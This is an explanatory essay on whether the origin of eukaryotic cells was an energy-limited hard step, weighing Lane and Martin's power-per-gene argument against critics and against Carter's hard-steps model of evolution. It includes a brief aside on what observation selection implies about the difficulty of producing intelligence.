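# The origin of complex cells as a hard step: the energy argument and what it implies about AI

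## Why did Lane and Martin think complex cells needed mitochondria?

Animals, plants, fungi, algae and amoebae are all made of eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and are usually far larger than bacteria. Life on Earth is about four billion years old, and for roughly the first half of that time there were no eukaryotic cells. All living eukaryotes descend from one common ancestor, and biologists call the evolution of the first eukaryotic cells from simpler ones eukaryogenesis. Nick Lane is an evolutionary biochemist at University College London, and William Martin studies molecular evolution at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf. In their 2010 paper, *The energetics of genome complexity*, they proposed that a cell could become complex only after it had taken in a particular bacterium. The descendants of that bacterium are mitochondria, the compartments that make most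 of the usable energy in a typical eukaryotic cell.

The proposal also interests people outside cell biology, because it might explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. The economist Robin Hanson used the name Great Filter for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilization, and the origin of complex cells is a natural candidate because it happened only once in four billion years. It may have been a hard step, meaning a necessary evolutionary step whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The origin of complex cells also matters to people who ask whether engineers can build an artificial intelligence to match human intelligence. People often argue that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, producing intelligence cannot be very difficult. But that evidence is open to an observation selection effect, a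 bias that arises because observers can only look back from places that produced observers. They will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens.

### Two kinds of cell, one source of power

Biologists group bacteria and archaea as prokaryotes, which are usually small cells without a nucleus or mitochondria. The two look much alike under a microscope, but their genes and biochemistry differ deeply. Complex cells, or eukaryotes, arose when a bacterium settled permanently inside a host cell, which most large genome studies identify as an archaeon. Biologists call this lasting partnership, in which one cell lives inside another, endosymbiosis. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which still carry a small genome inherited from their free-living ancestor.

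Prokaryotes and mitochondria make energy in the same way. In respiration, proteins in a membrane strip electrons from food and pass them along a chain to oxygen or a substitute. This current drives pumps that push protons (hydrogen nuclei) across the membrane. In *How Energy Flow Shapes The Evolution Of Life*, Lane (2018) compares this to a hydroelectric dam. Protons build up on one side like water in a reservoir, then flow back through a rotating protein that acts as the turbine and makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. The voltage is only 150 to 200 millivolts, but the membrane is about five millionths of a millimetre thick, so the field across it reaches some 30 million volts per metre, about the strength of a lightning bolt. Lane and Martin based their argument on where respiration happens. Prokaryotes mostly use the membrane that encloses the cell, while eukaryotes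 use the inner membranes of their mitochondria, and a single cell may have hundreds or thousands of mitochondria.

Lane and Martin wanted to explain why prokaryotes had stayed simple. They observed that nearly every supposedly eukaryotic trait appears in some prokaryote: internal membranes, straight chromosomes, a moving internal skeleton, predation, giant size, even bacteria living inside bacteria. But no prokaryote has combined them all. They used this to argue against rival explanations. If circular chromosomes were the obstacle, bacteria with straight ones should have become complex. If early eukaryotes became complex because their small populations could tolerate bloated genomes, small populations of bacteria should have become complex too. Oxygen can't explain the difference either, since many bacteria respire it, and many of them respire faster per gram than eukaryotes do. This reasoning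 shows that none of these factors is enough alone, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them.

### What a gene costs

Copying a gene takes little energy. According to earlier work on microbes that Lane and Martin used, DNA replication uses about 2% of a growing cell's energy budget, while making proteins uses about 75%. A bacterium with ten times its present DNA would therefore need about 20% of its present budget for copying, which it could perhaps manage. But a gene has no effect until the cell makes the protein it encodes, and ten times as many genes would mean ten times as many kinds of protein to make.

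They worked this through for *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which has about 4,400 proteins. Each protein takes on average 0.017% of the cell's energy (75% divided by 4,400). If the cell acquired 40,000 more proteins and halved the energy it used on the old ones to supply them, each new protein would get about 0.0009% of the cell's energy, roughly a twentieth of what an existing protein had before. The cell would also have only half its respiratory chain and half its ribosomes, the machines that assemble proteins. Lane and Martin concluded that a tenfold rise in gene number requires something close to a tenfold rise in energy.

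Lane and Martin used ribosome counts to answer the objection that new genes might require little energy, because a cell might make only a few copies of each new protein and use them to regulate the others. *E. coli* has up to 13,000 ribosomes, and a human liver cell has 13 million on one of its internal membrane systems alone, so eukaryotes evidently make far more protein. Lane and Martin also argued that a bacterium has no use for a eukaryote's regulators without the structures that those regulators control.

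Lane and Martin compared the two kinds of cell by power per gene, which is a cell's metabolic power divided by its number of genes. The units are the picowatt (pW), a trillionth of a watt, and the femtowatt (fW), a thousandth of a picowatt. Their average bacterium has about three times the metabolic rate per gram of their average protozoan, a single-celled eukaryote, but the protozoan weighs about 15,000 times as much. Their comparison is as follows.

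| | Bacterium | Protozoan | Protozoan's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per cell | 0.49 pW | 2,286 pW | about 4,600-fold |
| Number of genes | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4-fold |
| Power per gene | 0.1 fW | 115 fW | about 1,200-fold |
| Power per gene if the bacterium had 20,000 genes | 0.025 fW | 115 fW | about 4,600-fold |
| The same, with the bacterium enlarged to protozoan size | 0.0005 fW | 115 fW | about 230,000-fold |

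The journal version of the paper at one point gives the bacterium's power as 0.49 nanowatts, and it gives the diluted figure as 0.03 picowatts per gene. Both are a thousand times too large. The paper's table lists the bacterium's power as 0.49 picowatts, and only that value gives 0.1 femtowatts per gene.

Lane and Martin got from 4,600 to 230,000 by dividing the enlarged bacterium's power per gene by 50, reasoning that ATP production follows membrane area while the demand for protein follows volume. If a spherical bacterium grew from a radius of 1 micrometre to 50, it would have 2,500 times as much outer membrane but 125,000 times the volume, and so 50 times less membrane per unit of volume. Its total power would rise, but the power available to each part of the interior would fall.

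In *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2011), Lane explained more fully how this affects the genes. He conceded that surface area alone would leave a giant bacterium only about eightfold short of energy, and that folded internal membranes might make up the difference. But a cell can read one copy of its genome only so fast, so a bacterium with a large and active interior must carry extra copies in proportion to its volume. Those copies must share an energy supply that has grown only in proportion to its surface area. For a bacterium scaled up 25-fold in width, which matches the 15,000-fold difference in volume between average bacterial and eukaryotic cells, he calculated a 115,000-fold gap. He kept the figure of 230,000 for a bacterium the size of a large amoeba.

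These numbers are rough. The averages come from 55 samples of bacteria and 12 of protozoa, and the spread in metabolic rate within each group is larger than the mean. Lane and Martin wrote that differences of one or two orders of magnitude might not be meaningful, but that differences of four to six certainly were. The measured gap between their two average cells is about three orders of magnitude, and the rest comes from a hypothetical bacterium. Their table of real species, which accounts for cells with several genome copies, gives bacteria 0.01 to 0.02 fW per gene and eukaryotes 0.7 to 222 fW. At the low end, the eukaryotic advantage is less than a hundredfold. Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov dispute that there is an energetic barrier at all in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015).

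### Why a bacterium cannot simply grow

Lane and Martin argued that bacteria could not overcome an energy limit just by folding more membrane into their interiors, as photosynthetic cyanobacteria and many other bacteria already do, because some genes must sit beside the membrane. Their evidence was the DNA that mitochondria have kept. Mitochondria that make ATP across a membrane always retain a few genes for proteins of the respiratory chain, and those that have lost their DNA have lost this ability too. The biochemist John Allen hypothesized that the genes stay because the voltage across the membrane needs quick local adjustment. When one mitochondrion runs short of a component, it can use its own genes to make more. If this adjustment fails, the ATP supply collapses and leaking free radicals can trigger cell death. Lane and Martin noted that their argument would hold even if Allen had the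 reason wrong, as long as some genes must sit beside the membrane.

If the same rule applies to bacteria, a bacterium that extends its energy-making membrane must place more DNA along it. It has no stripped-down genome to use, so it needs complete copies of its full one. Giant bacteria fit this prediction. *Epulopiscium fishelsoni*, which lives in the guts of surgeonfish, grows to 0.6 millimetres and is extremely polyploid, meaning that each cell has many copies of the whole genome. It may hold as many as 600,000, spaced along its outer membrane. Lane and Martin used a figure of 200,000 copies, each of 3.8 megabases (Mb, millions of letters of DNA), which comes to 760,000 Mb in a single cell. A eukaryote of similar size with 200,000 copies of a typical mitochondrial genome, which is only 30,000 letters long, has 6,000 Mb of mitochondrial DNA, less than a hundredth as much.

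*Thiomargarita namibiensis*, another giant bacterium, keeps thousands of genomes in a thin living layer around an inert, fluid-filled interior. In Lane and Martin's table, it weighs as much as the amoeba *Amoeba proteus*. The amoeba has 20 times the bacterium's total power. Its power per gene is about 20,000 times higher, mostly because Lane and Martin divide the bacterium's power among 10,000 copies of its genome. These cases are good evidence that big bacteria need many genomes, but weaker evidence that membranes need genes beside them, because extra copies would also help a large cell make enough protein, a reason Lane himself gave in 2011.

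Mitochondria avoided this problem because they began as separate cells that reproduced on their own. Inside the host, symbionts with shorter genomes copied themselves faster and left more descendants. Over many generations, the symbionts lost most of their genes, some of which moved to the host's chromosomes. The genome copies in a giant bacterium do not compete in this way, so they remain complete. Lane estimated the energy saved in a host with 200,000 symbionts, each with 4,000 kinds of protein and 1,000 copies of each. If the symbionts could do without 5% of their genes, the saving would be about 50 trillion ATP over a 24-hour life cycle. In principle, that is enough energy to make 800 micrometres of actin filament, part of the cell's internal skeleton, every second.

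Bacteria have plasmids, which are pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome, but Lane and Martin knew of none that did the work of a mitochondrial genome. They suggested this was because a bacterium would have to maintain many copies of the right plasmid, and machinery to hold them at the membrane, before it gained any energy, whereas a symbiont benefits its host from the start.

The resulting cell has thousands of tiny genomes beside its energy-making membranes and a nuclear genome that is free to grow. Lane and Martin cite estimates that the common ancestor of eukaryotes had gained about 3,000 new gene families, and they argued that no prokaryote could have had enough energy to evolve them. They thought spare energy allowed genomes to expand but did not force them to, a role Lane called "permissive, not prescriptive" in 2011.

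In *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, Martin (2025) restated the core of the proposal, that extra ATP mattered because it let the cell make experimental proteins in addition to the ones it needed, not because it let the cell grow bigger. He also estimated that the first symbionts could have doubled the host's available ATP, but only if the host lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and received genes from the symbiont that let it feed on amino acids from outside. This is far less than the 200,000-fold figure, which describes the increase in energy available per gene once the partnership was fully developed.

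### A necessary partnership and a unique one

Lane and Martin claimed that complexity required mitochondria and that the partnership which produced mitochondria happened once. Their energy calculation supports only the first claim. Bacteria might need a partner to become complex and yet find partners readily, in which case complex life would be common even though it required mitochondria.

The evidence that complex cells arose only once comes from comparing living cells. Eukaryotes of every kind share the positions of many introns (stretches of DNA that interrupt genes), the structure of the pores in the nucleus, and the two-step cell division that underlies sex. Lane argued in 2011 that only common descent plausibly explains so much agreement. He admitted that complex cells could have arisen several times, with only one line surviving, but he doubted that the others had died out. At least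 1,000 species of simple eukaryote live today without ordinary mitochondria, so cells of intermediate complexity can evidently survive. Yet all of these species descend from more complex eukaryotes, and none evolved directly from prokaryotes.

Lane argued that the partnership should be rare because it is hard for one prokaryote to get inside another, and he knew of only two living examples of this. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, noted that of some 10<sup>40</sup> prokaryotes that have ever lived, one became the mitochondrion and one became its host. However, an event that happened once was not necessarily improbable.

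Lane and Martin named four discoveries that would refute their hypothesis:

- a bacterium whose basic genome, counted once, is as large as an average eukaryote's (thousands of megabases) and which makes its energy across its outer membrane
- a eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria
- a giant bacterium that respires at a high rate without extreme polyploidy
- giant prokaryotes with thousands of plasmids at the membrane, all devoted to energy production

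Biologists once believed that archezoa, a group of simple protists, were eukaryotes whose ancestors had never had mitochondria. Genetic studies then showed that every known member had lost its mitochondria. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (January 2026) still reports no exceptions. All four discoveries on the list would bear on whether complex cells need mitochondria. The list rightly omits a second origin of complex cells through the capture of a different bacterium, which would end the claim of uniqueness but leave the energy argument untouched. Lane and Martin also inferred that, if complexity needs mitochondria, the host must have been an ordinary prokaryote, and the nucleus, sex and the ability to engulf prey must have come later. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025) disputes that order.

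In their closing sentence, Lane and Martin extended the argument to other planets. Because it rests on energy, they wrote, "the same is likely to be true of any complex life elsewhere". In the 2018 lecture, Lane said he expected bacteria throughout the universe, because the rock, water and carbon dioxide from which he thinks life began are common. He thought complex life might be rare, because it is hard for a bacterium to enter another cell, and the chances of disaster are high once it is inside. He said that if he ever met aliens, he would ask whether they had mitochondria, and he would bet that they did.

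Lane was more guarded in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Nick Lane*. He called the eukaryotic cell the biggest of several bottlenecks on the way to intelligence, but declined to say that only Earth had passed it. The interviewer found it hard to believe that evolution on billions of planets would find no other solution, and Lane granted that he could not rule one out. But he argued that six or seven unrelated kinds of bacteria on Earth have become giants, and all of them ended up with extreme polyploidy and without a eukaryote's internal transport. He also allowed that prokaryotes may have taken in other cells scores of times and then lost them, in which case keeping a partner would be harder than acquiring one.

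## Does the energy calculation hold up?

The figure of 230,000 depends on the last step of the calculation, in which Lane and Martin enlarged a bacterium with 20,000 genes to protozoan size. Membrane per unit of volume falls 50-fold in the enlarged cell, so they divided the bacterium's original power per gene by 50 and got 0.0005 fW. But they did not account for the enlarged cell having far more membrane in total.

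The following calculation uses only Lane and Martin's inputs, but it is not theirs. A bacterium with 50 times the radius has 2,500 times the surface, so if power rises with surface, it makes about 1,225 pW. With one genome of 20,000 genes, it has 61 fW per gene, about half the protozoan's 115 fW. The shortfall is larger if the bacterium grows only to the average protozoan's real mass, about 15,000 times the bacterium's original mass. Its radius then rises 25-fold and its power about 620-fold, which gives 15 fW per gene, the roughly eightfold shortfall that Lane conceded in 2011.

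The published 0.0005 fW comes from further dividing the 61 fW by 125,000, the factor by which the volume has grown. It is therefore the power per gene in each bacterium-sized parcel of the giant cell. If the giant cell carries one genome per parcel, it is also the power per copy of a gene. The protozoan's 115 fW is for the whole cell. Dividing that by 125,000 as well gives 0.0009 fW, which is again about twice the giant cell's figure.

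Lane and Martin counted genome copies because they thought a giant bacterium needs many of them, both to keep genes beside its membrane and to make enough protein. But neither reason shows that every copy needs its own full energy supply. Suppose a bacterium grows a thousandfold in volume and carries a thousand genomes. It needs a thousand times as much of each protein, and each copy of the gene supplies a thousandth of that, so the cell uses the same share of its energy on the protein as before.

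Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez made this objection in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (2022). They added that when Lane and Martin calculated power per gene, they counted a bacterium's extra genomes but ignored the many gene copies in a eukaryote's mitochondria. Lane and Martin did include mitochondrial DNA when they compared power per megabase. In that comparison, a protozoan with 200,000 mitochondria has 0.25 pW per megabase and an average bacterium has 0.08, only a threefold difference.

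### What cells spend

Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, and his colleague Georgi Marinov rejected power per gene altogether. *Response to Martin and colleagues* (Lynch and Marinov, 2018) compares it to rating a car's fuel economy by dividing the size of the tank by the number of parts. They instead measured how much energy a cell needs to build another cell, and did so in 2015 for cells of widely different sizes. Their method, an established one that dates back at least to 1960, uses cultures growing at different speeds on food of known energy value. Faster-dividing cells eat faster, and plotting the rate of eating against the rate of division separates the energy used for growth from the energy used to stay alive.

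Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, summarized the results as two formulas. For a cell of volume V, in cubic micrometres, the costs in billions of ATP at 20 °C are:

- growth: 27V<sup>0.97</sup> for each new cell
- maintenance: 0.39V<sup>0.88</sup> per hour

Neither exponent differs significantly from 1, the value at which the energy a cell needs would rise in exact proportion to its volume. A cell of 1 cubic micrometre, about the size of *E. coli*, needs 27 billion ATP molecules for growth. A cell with 1,000 times the volume needs about 810 times as many. Bacteria and eukaryotes lie on the same lines, with no jump between them. Chiyomaru and Takemoto found similar continuity in metabolic rates.

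If surface area limited bacteria, their output of new biomass should rise only as V<sup>0.67</sup>, where V is cell volume. Lynch and Marinov estimated V<sup>1.14</sup> for bacteria, with a standard error of 0.12, and V<sup>0.84</sup> for eukaryotes. In their data, larger eukaryotes produce biomass more slowly for their size than smaller ones do, while bacteria show no such decline.

They also found that energy-making machinery takes up little of the bacterial membrane. They calculated that ATP synthase, the rotating protein that makes ATP, fills about 1.8% of the *E. coli* cell membrane. (Their inputs, 3,018 complexes of 64 square nanometres each on 15.8 square micrometres of membrane, give 1.2%.) The respiratory chain takes up about five times as much room as ATP synthase, on average 5.5% of a bacterium's membrane. Mitochondria also add less membrane than pictures of cells packed with them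 suggest. In the species measured, the combined outer surface of a cell's mitochondria is typically about as large as the cell's own surface and never more than five times larger. Their inner membranes have roughly two to five times the area of the outer ones.

These results are good evidence that living eukaryotes have no great energy surplus for their size. They are weaker evidence about what bacteria could become, because a smooth trend from small bacteria to large eukaryotes does not show that bacteria could evolve to the larger sizes. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez noticed that in Lynch and Marinov's data the number of ATP synthases rises faster than cell surface area, so a large enough cell would run out of room for them in its cell membrane. Lynch and Marinov estimated that the respiratory chain of a typical eukaryote in their sample would fill about 30% of the cell membrane if it had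 to fit there.

Lynch and Marinov instead explain large genomes through population genetics. A new gene uses more ATP in a eukaryote than in a bacterium, but a smaller share of the cell's total energy. Selection can remove extra DNA only if the disadvantage from this relative energy use is larger than the random fluctuations in gene frequency, which are stronger in small populations. Large cells usually live in smaller populations, so they can accumulate DNA that selection would remove from bacteria. This explanation doesn't require extra energy from mitochondria, but it assumes that large cells already exist, and a shortage of membrane could be one reason bacteria stayed small.

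### Two disputes over the data

In 2016 Lane and Martin replied that their critics had neglected ribosomes. Lynch and Marinov answered by collecting ribosome counts, and found that the number per cell rises with cell volume (V) as V<sup>0.82</sup> across bacteria and eukaryotes. By that rule, a cell with 1,000 times the volume has only about 290 times as many ribosomes. Cell size would then explain most of the thousandfold gap in ribosome number between *E. coli* and a liver cell, which Lane and Martin had cited in 2010.

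After a reader reported mistakes in the ribosome table, *Correction* (Lynch and Marinov, 2018) changed the volumes of ten kinds of cell and the ribosome counts of seven. The replotted trend was very similar and fitted the points slightly better. Martin and colleagues then questioned whether many of the volume data existed. Lynch and Marinov replied that the citations were in other tables of the same paper, but conceded that they had not said so. The errors therefore do not support the claim of a jump.

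Martin has since disputed the energy figures themselves, arguing in 2025 that Lynch and Marinov overstate the energy needed to make an amino acid, the building block of proteins, about 84-fold. They count 23.5 ATP for each one, whereas the steps that *E. coli* carries out from glucose use about 0.28 ATP on average. Most of the difference is an opportunity cost, the ATP that the cell could have gained by burning the raw material instead of building with it. In 2026 Martin added up estimates of this kind for a whole *E. coli* cell and got 44 billion ATP per division, while laboratory cultures supply about 10 billion. To reach 44 billion, a cell would have to extract about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, but it can extract only about 30.

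Martin is right that a cell cannot use ATP it never makes. But his correction does not restore the energy gap between the two kinds of cell, because Lynch and Marinov derived their scaling formulas from the food that cultures consumed, not by adding up the energy needed to make amino acids. They also wrote that only about 15% of the energy in biosynthesis comes directly from ATP. Fifteen per cent of their 27 billion is about 4 billion, close to the 5.8 billion that Martin accepts as the direct energy requirement for building the cell, so much of the disagreement is about what that requirement should include.

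His objection about metabolism is harder to answer. In the models he criticizes, the host and symbiont live on the same food in the same way, so they can only compete for it. If the host lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, as Martin thinks, the partnership could have freed ATP that would never show up in a comparison of modern cells. Whether it did depends on what the host was, which no one knows for certain.

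### How large a bacterium could grow

Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez took a position between the two sides. They accepted the scaling formulas but asked at what size a cell without mitochondria, and without folded inner membranes, would run short of surface. Their measure is the respiratory deficit:

respiratory deficit = membrane needed for respiration ÷ membrane available for it

Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez calculated the membrane a cell needs by dividing its ATP use per hour by the output of one set of respiratory proteins, then multiplying by the area that set occupies. The membrane available is the cell's surface multiplied by the largest share it can give to respiration. The membrane needed rises almost in proportion to the cell's volume (V), but the cell's surface rises only as V<sup>0.67</sup>, so the deficit grows as the cell does. At a deficit of 1, the cell needs all the membrane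 available and has reached its size limit. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez found that this limit depends heavily on how the cell lives.

| Time between divisions | Membrane share for respiration | Shape | Largest volume (cubic micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | sphere | about 1 |
| 1 hour | 18% | sphere | about 10 |
| 1 hour | 8% | flattened | about 10 |
| 10 hours | 8% | sphere | about 500 |
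| 10 hours | 18% | flattened | over 100,000 |

The first row describes a cell much like *E. coli*, which is about that size. Slower division helps most because the cell can spread the energy needed for growth over more time. Using the measured division times of real eukaryotes, the researchers found that cells of up to about 10,000 cubic micrometres could in theory have respired across their outer membrane alone. So the membrane's surface area limits how fast a large cell can grow more than how big it can get. That is still a handicap, since a slow-growing cell may lose out to faster competitors.

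They then calculated how much energy each arrangement of genomes uses. In their model, a bacterium needs another full genome for every one or two cubic micrometres of volume, while a eukaryote keeps one nuclear genome and adds copies only of its small mitochondrial genomes. For genomes of 1 to 10 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), the eukaryotic arrangement leaves less than 10% more energy for everything else, across a wide range of cell sizes. At 30 million, enough for 20,000 genes and a good deal of regulatory DNA, the advantage is about 20%, far less than 200,000-fold.

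In the model, the energy a bacterium needs for its DNA rises steeply with genome size. Each base pair takes 101 ATP, and growing a cubic micrometre of cell takes 27 billion. With one genome per cubic micrometre, a genome of about 270 million base pairs would therefore use all of the cell's energy. Growing larger doesn't raise this limit, because the number of genomes grows too. If a bacterium can use 2% to 10% of its energy for DNA, its genome can reach roughly 6 to 30 million base pairs. The largest known bacterial genomes have about 16 million.

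Martin considers this study invalid because it uses Lynch and Marinov's energy estimates. His criticism largely doesn't apply to the membrane results, because Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez left opportunity costs out of that part of the model. They included them in the DNA calculation, but Martin's figures lower both the energy needed to make DNA and the cell's total energy budget, so the share that goes to DNA changes by less than a factor of two.

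The giant bacterium *Thiomargarita magnifica*, which Jean-Marie Volland and colleagues described in 2022, fits this intermediate picture. It forms threads about a centimetre long and packs its DNA and ribosomes into small membrane-bound compartments. It has ATP synthase on its internal membranes, so it has overcome the shortage of membrane surface without mitochondria. It also carries hundreds of thousands of copies of its genome, as Lane and Martin would have predicted, and much of its interior is an inert, fluid-filled space.

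Gene counts also weaken the idea of an absolute barrier. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez list bacteria with 10,000 to 13,000 genes. *Monosiga brevicollis*, a single-celled relative of animals, has about 9,200, and baker's yeast has about 6,400. A cell can evidently have a nucleus, an internal skeleton and a transport system with no more genes than some bacteria have. The ancestor of complex cells therefore did not need enough energy to support 20,000 genes, though it still had to evolve the right ones.

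Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez concluded that the first eukaryotes did not need mitochondria, because their cells and genomes were probably small enough. The partnership may not have saved any energy on DNA at first, since the symbionts still carried full bacterial genomes. Later eukaryotes became larger, divided faster for their size and accumulated far more DNA, and that diversification did depend on mitochondria. The calculations support this conclusion better than they support either Lane and Martin's barrier or Lynch and Marinov's view that energy played no direct part, although they show only what was energetically possible, not what happened.

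### Was the host already complex?

The energy argument in its original form implies that mitochondria came before the nucleus, internal membranes and elaborate skeleton. If the host had acquired much of this before it took in the bacterium, complexity could begin on a prokaryote's energy supply. Marinov and Lynch, in *Mitochondria, bioenergetics and the origins of eukaryotic complexity*, set out three possibilities: the host was a full eukaryote lacking only mitochondria, an archaeon with some eukaryotic features, or a simple archaeon that became complex because of its symbiont. They thought the genetic studies of archezoa had largely refuted the first.

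The evidence on the other two comes mainly from the Asgard archaea, the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes. Biologists first knew them only from DNA in the environment, which contained many genes resembling those that eukaryotes use to shape and move membranes, and this suggested a complex host. But the first one grown in the laboratory, *Prometheoarchaeum syntrophicum*, had long protrusions and no internal membrane system. Marinov and Lynch also cite an analysis of Asgard genomes which predicts that these archaea cannot engulf prey. *Prometheoarchaeum* shows that a cell can have such genes without an internal membrane system, though an organism alive today is an imperfect guide to a relative that lived two billion years ago.

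*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026) traced the ancestry of genes in the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. Most of the conserved cellular systems came mainly from Asgard archaea. The bacterial group that gave rise to mitochondria contributed a limited share, mostly genes for producing energy and making iron–sulphur clusters, small components that many enzymes need. The researchers inferred that key features of eukaryotic organization evolved in the host's lineage before it captured the bacterium. Ancestry alone can't establish that order, because the host could have built new structures from its own genes after the bacterium arrived.

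*Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025) addressed the order more directly. Many eukaryotic structures depend on families of genes that arose when an older gene was copied and the copies took on different jobs. The researchers estimated the dates of these duplications with a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences into time, and compared them with the arrival of mitochondria. They placed the beginnings of the cell's skeleton, internal membranes and nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, and mitochondria after that.

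This is the best evidence so far against Lane and Martin's order of events, but it is not decisive. Few fossils are available to calibrate a molecular clock over such long periods, and the date of a gene duplication does not show when the finished structure appeared. An earlier genetic study that also favoured late mitochondria drew technical criticism. If the new dates are right, they fit well with Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez's conclusion that a small host could begin to grow complex and that mitochondria later removed the limits on its descendants' complexity.

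Martin objects that if complexity and mitochondria had arisen separately, two events, each with a chance of one in 10<sup>40</sup>, would have had to coincide, a chance of one in 10<sup>80</sup>. This calculation assumes that the two events are independent. A host that could already reshape its membranes might have been much more likely than other prokaryotes to take in a bacterium and keep it, and it would have left countless descendants that could also have done so.

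Enrique Muro and colleagues proposed a different kind of barrier in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025). They compared the lengths of genes and proteins across thousands of species. Among prokaryotes the two increase together, but once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, average protein length levels off near 500 amino acids while genes continue to lengthen. They argue that useful long proteins became too hard for evolution to find by trial and error, and that cells overcame this by adding DNA that does not code for protein and can regulate the genes that do. They date the change to about 2.6 billion years ago, which would put it before the duplication study's date for the arrival of mitochondria. The pattern in the lengths is clear, but it does not show that this search problem caused it. The weaker selection in small populations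 that Lynch and Marinov describe would also let non-coding DNA accumulate.

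## Was the origin of complex cells improbable?

The unresolved energy dispute does not settle whether the origin of complex cells was improbable, because a real energy barrier could have been easy to cross, and the partnership that produced mitochondria could have been very improbable even without one. Georgi Marinov rejects the barrier, but in a comment on Sandwalk's *Story-telling and the origin of eukaryotes* (2015) he said that it is extremely rare for one prokaryote to live inside another. None of the living examples he knew of had an archaeon as the host, whereas the host of the first mitochondria probably was one. People who think the step was improbable rely mainly on its date and the fact that it happened only once.

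### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, and the Earth is nearly 5 billion years old. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) retrace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter asked how long evolution would need, on average, to produce intelligent observers. If the average was far shorter than the Sun's life, observers should have appeared while the Earth was young. If the two were about equal, that would be a coincidence, because Carter saw nothing to connect the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If the average was far longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually do so late. Carter chose the last explanation, which implies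 that at least one step on the way to humans was hard.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrated a hard step with dice. Someone who can throw a die hundreds of times will easily get two sixes in a row, but someone with only a dozen throws probably won't. In his model the steps happen in a fixed order. Once the previous step is complete, each step has a small, constant chance of happening per year. If a planet stays habitable for T years, its chance of completing all n hard steps is roughly:

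λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub> × T<sup>n</sup> ÷ n!

Each λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of one step, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Because the chances are constant, every schedule of n dates has about the same probability, which depends only on the product of the lambdas. T<sup>n</sup> measures all the ways of placing n dates in the window, and dividing by n! keeps only those with the steps in the right order.

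Suppose that three steps each take 100 billion years on average and the window is 5.5 billion years long. About one planet in 36,000 will complete all three. If one step becomes a thousand times harder, only one planet in 36 million will succeed, but the successful planets will complete their steps at the same average dates. This is because every schedule is about equally likely, so the dates of n steps on a successful planet are distributed like n random points sorted into order. In a window of length T, the rth step comes on average at rT/(n + 1). This formula doesn't depend on the difficulty of the steps, so we can't infer from their spacing how hard they were.

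Robin Hanson illustrated this with someone who has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly every attempt fails. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their averages. The third takes 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about the same time is left at the end.

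The time left in the habitable window gives a rough idea of how many hard steps there were. Carter first estimated one or two. Later climate models suggested that the warming Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1 billion years, not 5 billion, and in 2007 he raised the estimate to between four and eight. If the window is 5.5 billion years with 1.1 billion remaining, and there were seven hard steps, then all seven fell in the first 80% of the window. A single random point has a 0.8 chance of falling there, so the chance that all seven do is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%. Finishing so early would therefore be only mildly surprising.

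| Hard steps | Average time left at the end (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |

### What the date of complex cells reveals

On this timeline the window opened 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest fossils that Mills and colleagues treat as secure evidence of eukaryotes are 1.63 to 1.67 billion years old. That is halfway through the window, where the fourth of seven hard steps would fall on average. Carter used a slightly longer window and counted the origin of eukaryotes as the third of six steps. The match with the fourth step means little, because the standard deviation of that step's date is about 0.9 billion years, more than the average gap between steps.

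The date is also uncertain. Fossils that clearly belong to the descendants of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes go back only 1.03 to 1.06 billion years. In *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) report that estimates for the origin of this group range from more than 2.5 billion to less than 1 billion years ago. They also describe new microfossils from northern Australia that may extend the fossil record back by hundreds of millions of years. Even an exact date wouldn't show how hard the step was, because average waits of a hundred billion and ten trillion years would lead to the same expected date.

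The Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, treats the even spacing of major steps as evidence for the model. Mills and colleagues, who criticise the model, agree that the usual candidates fit this pattern. These are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. The shortest is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion.

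But random points are usually less evenly spaced than this. If five steps divide a span into four random gaps, the longest gap averages about half the span and the shortest about a sixteenth. The shortest gap would be at least as large as the observed one only 2% to 7% of the time. This may be partly because people choose candidates for their spacing. Watson requires hard steps to be well spread through Earth's history, and a list chosen that way can't count as evidence for the model.

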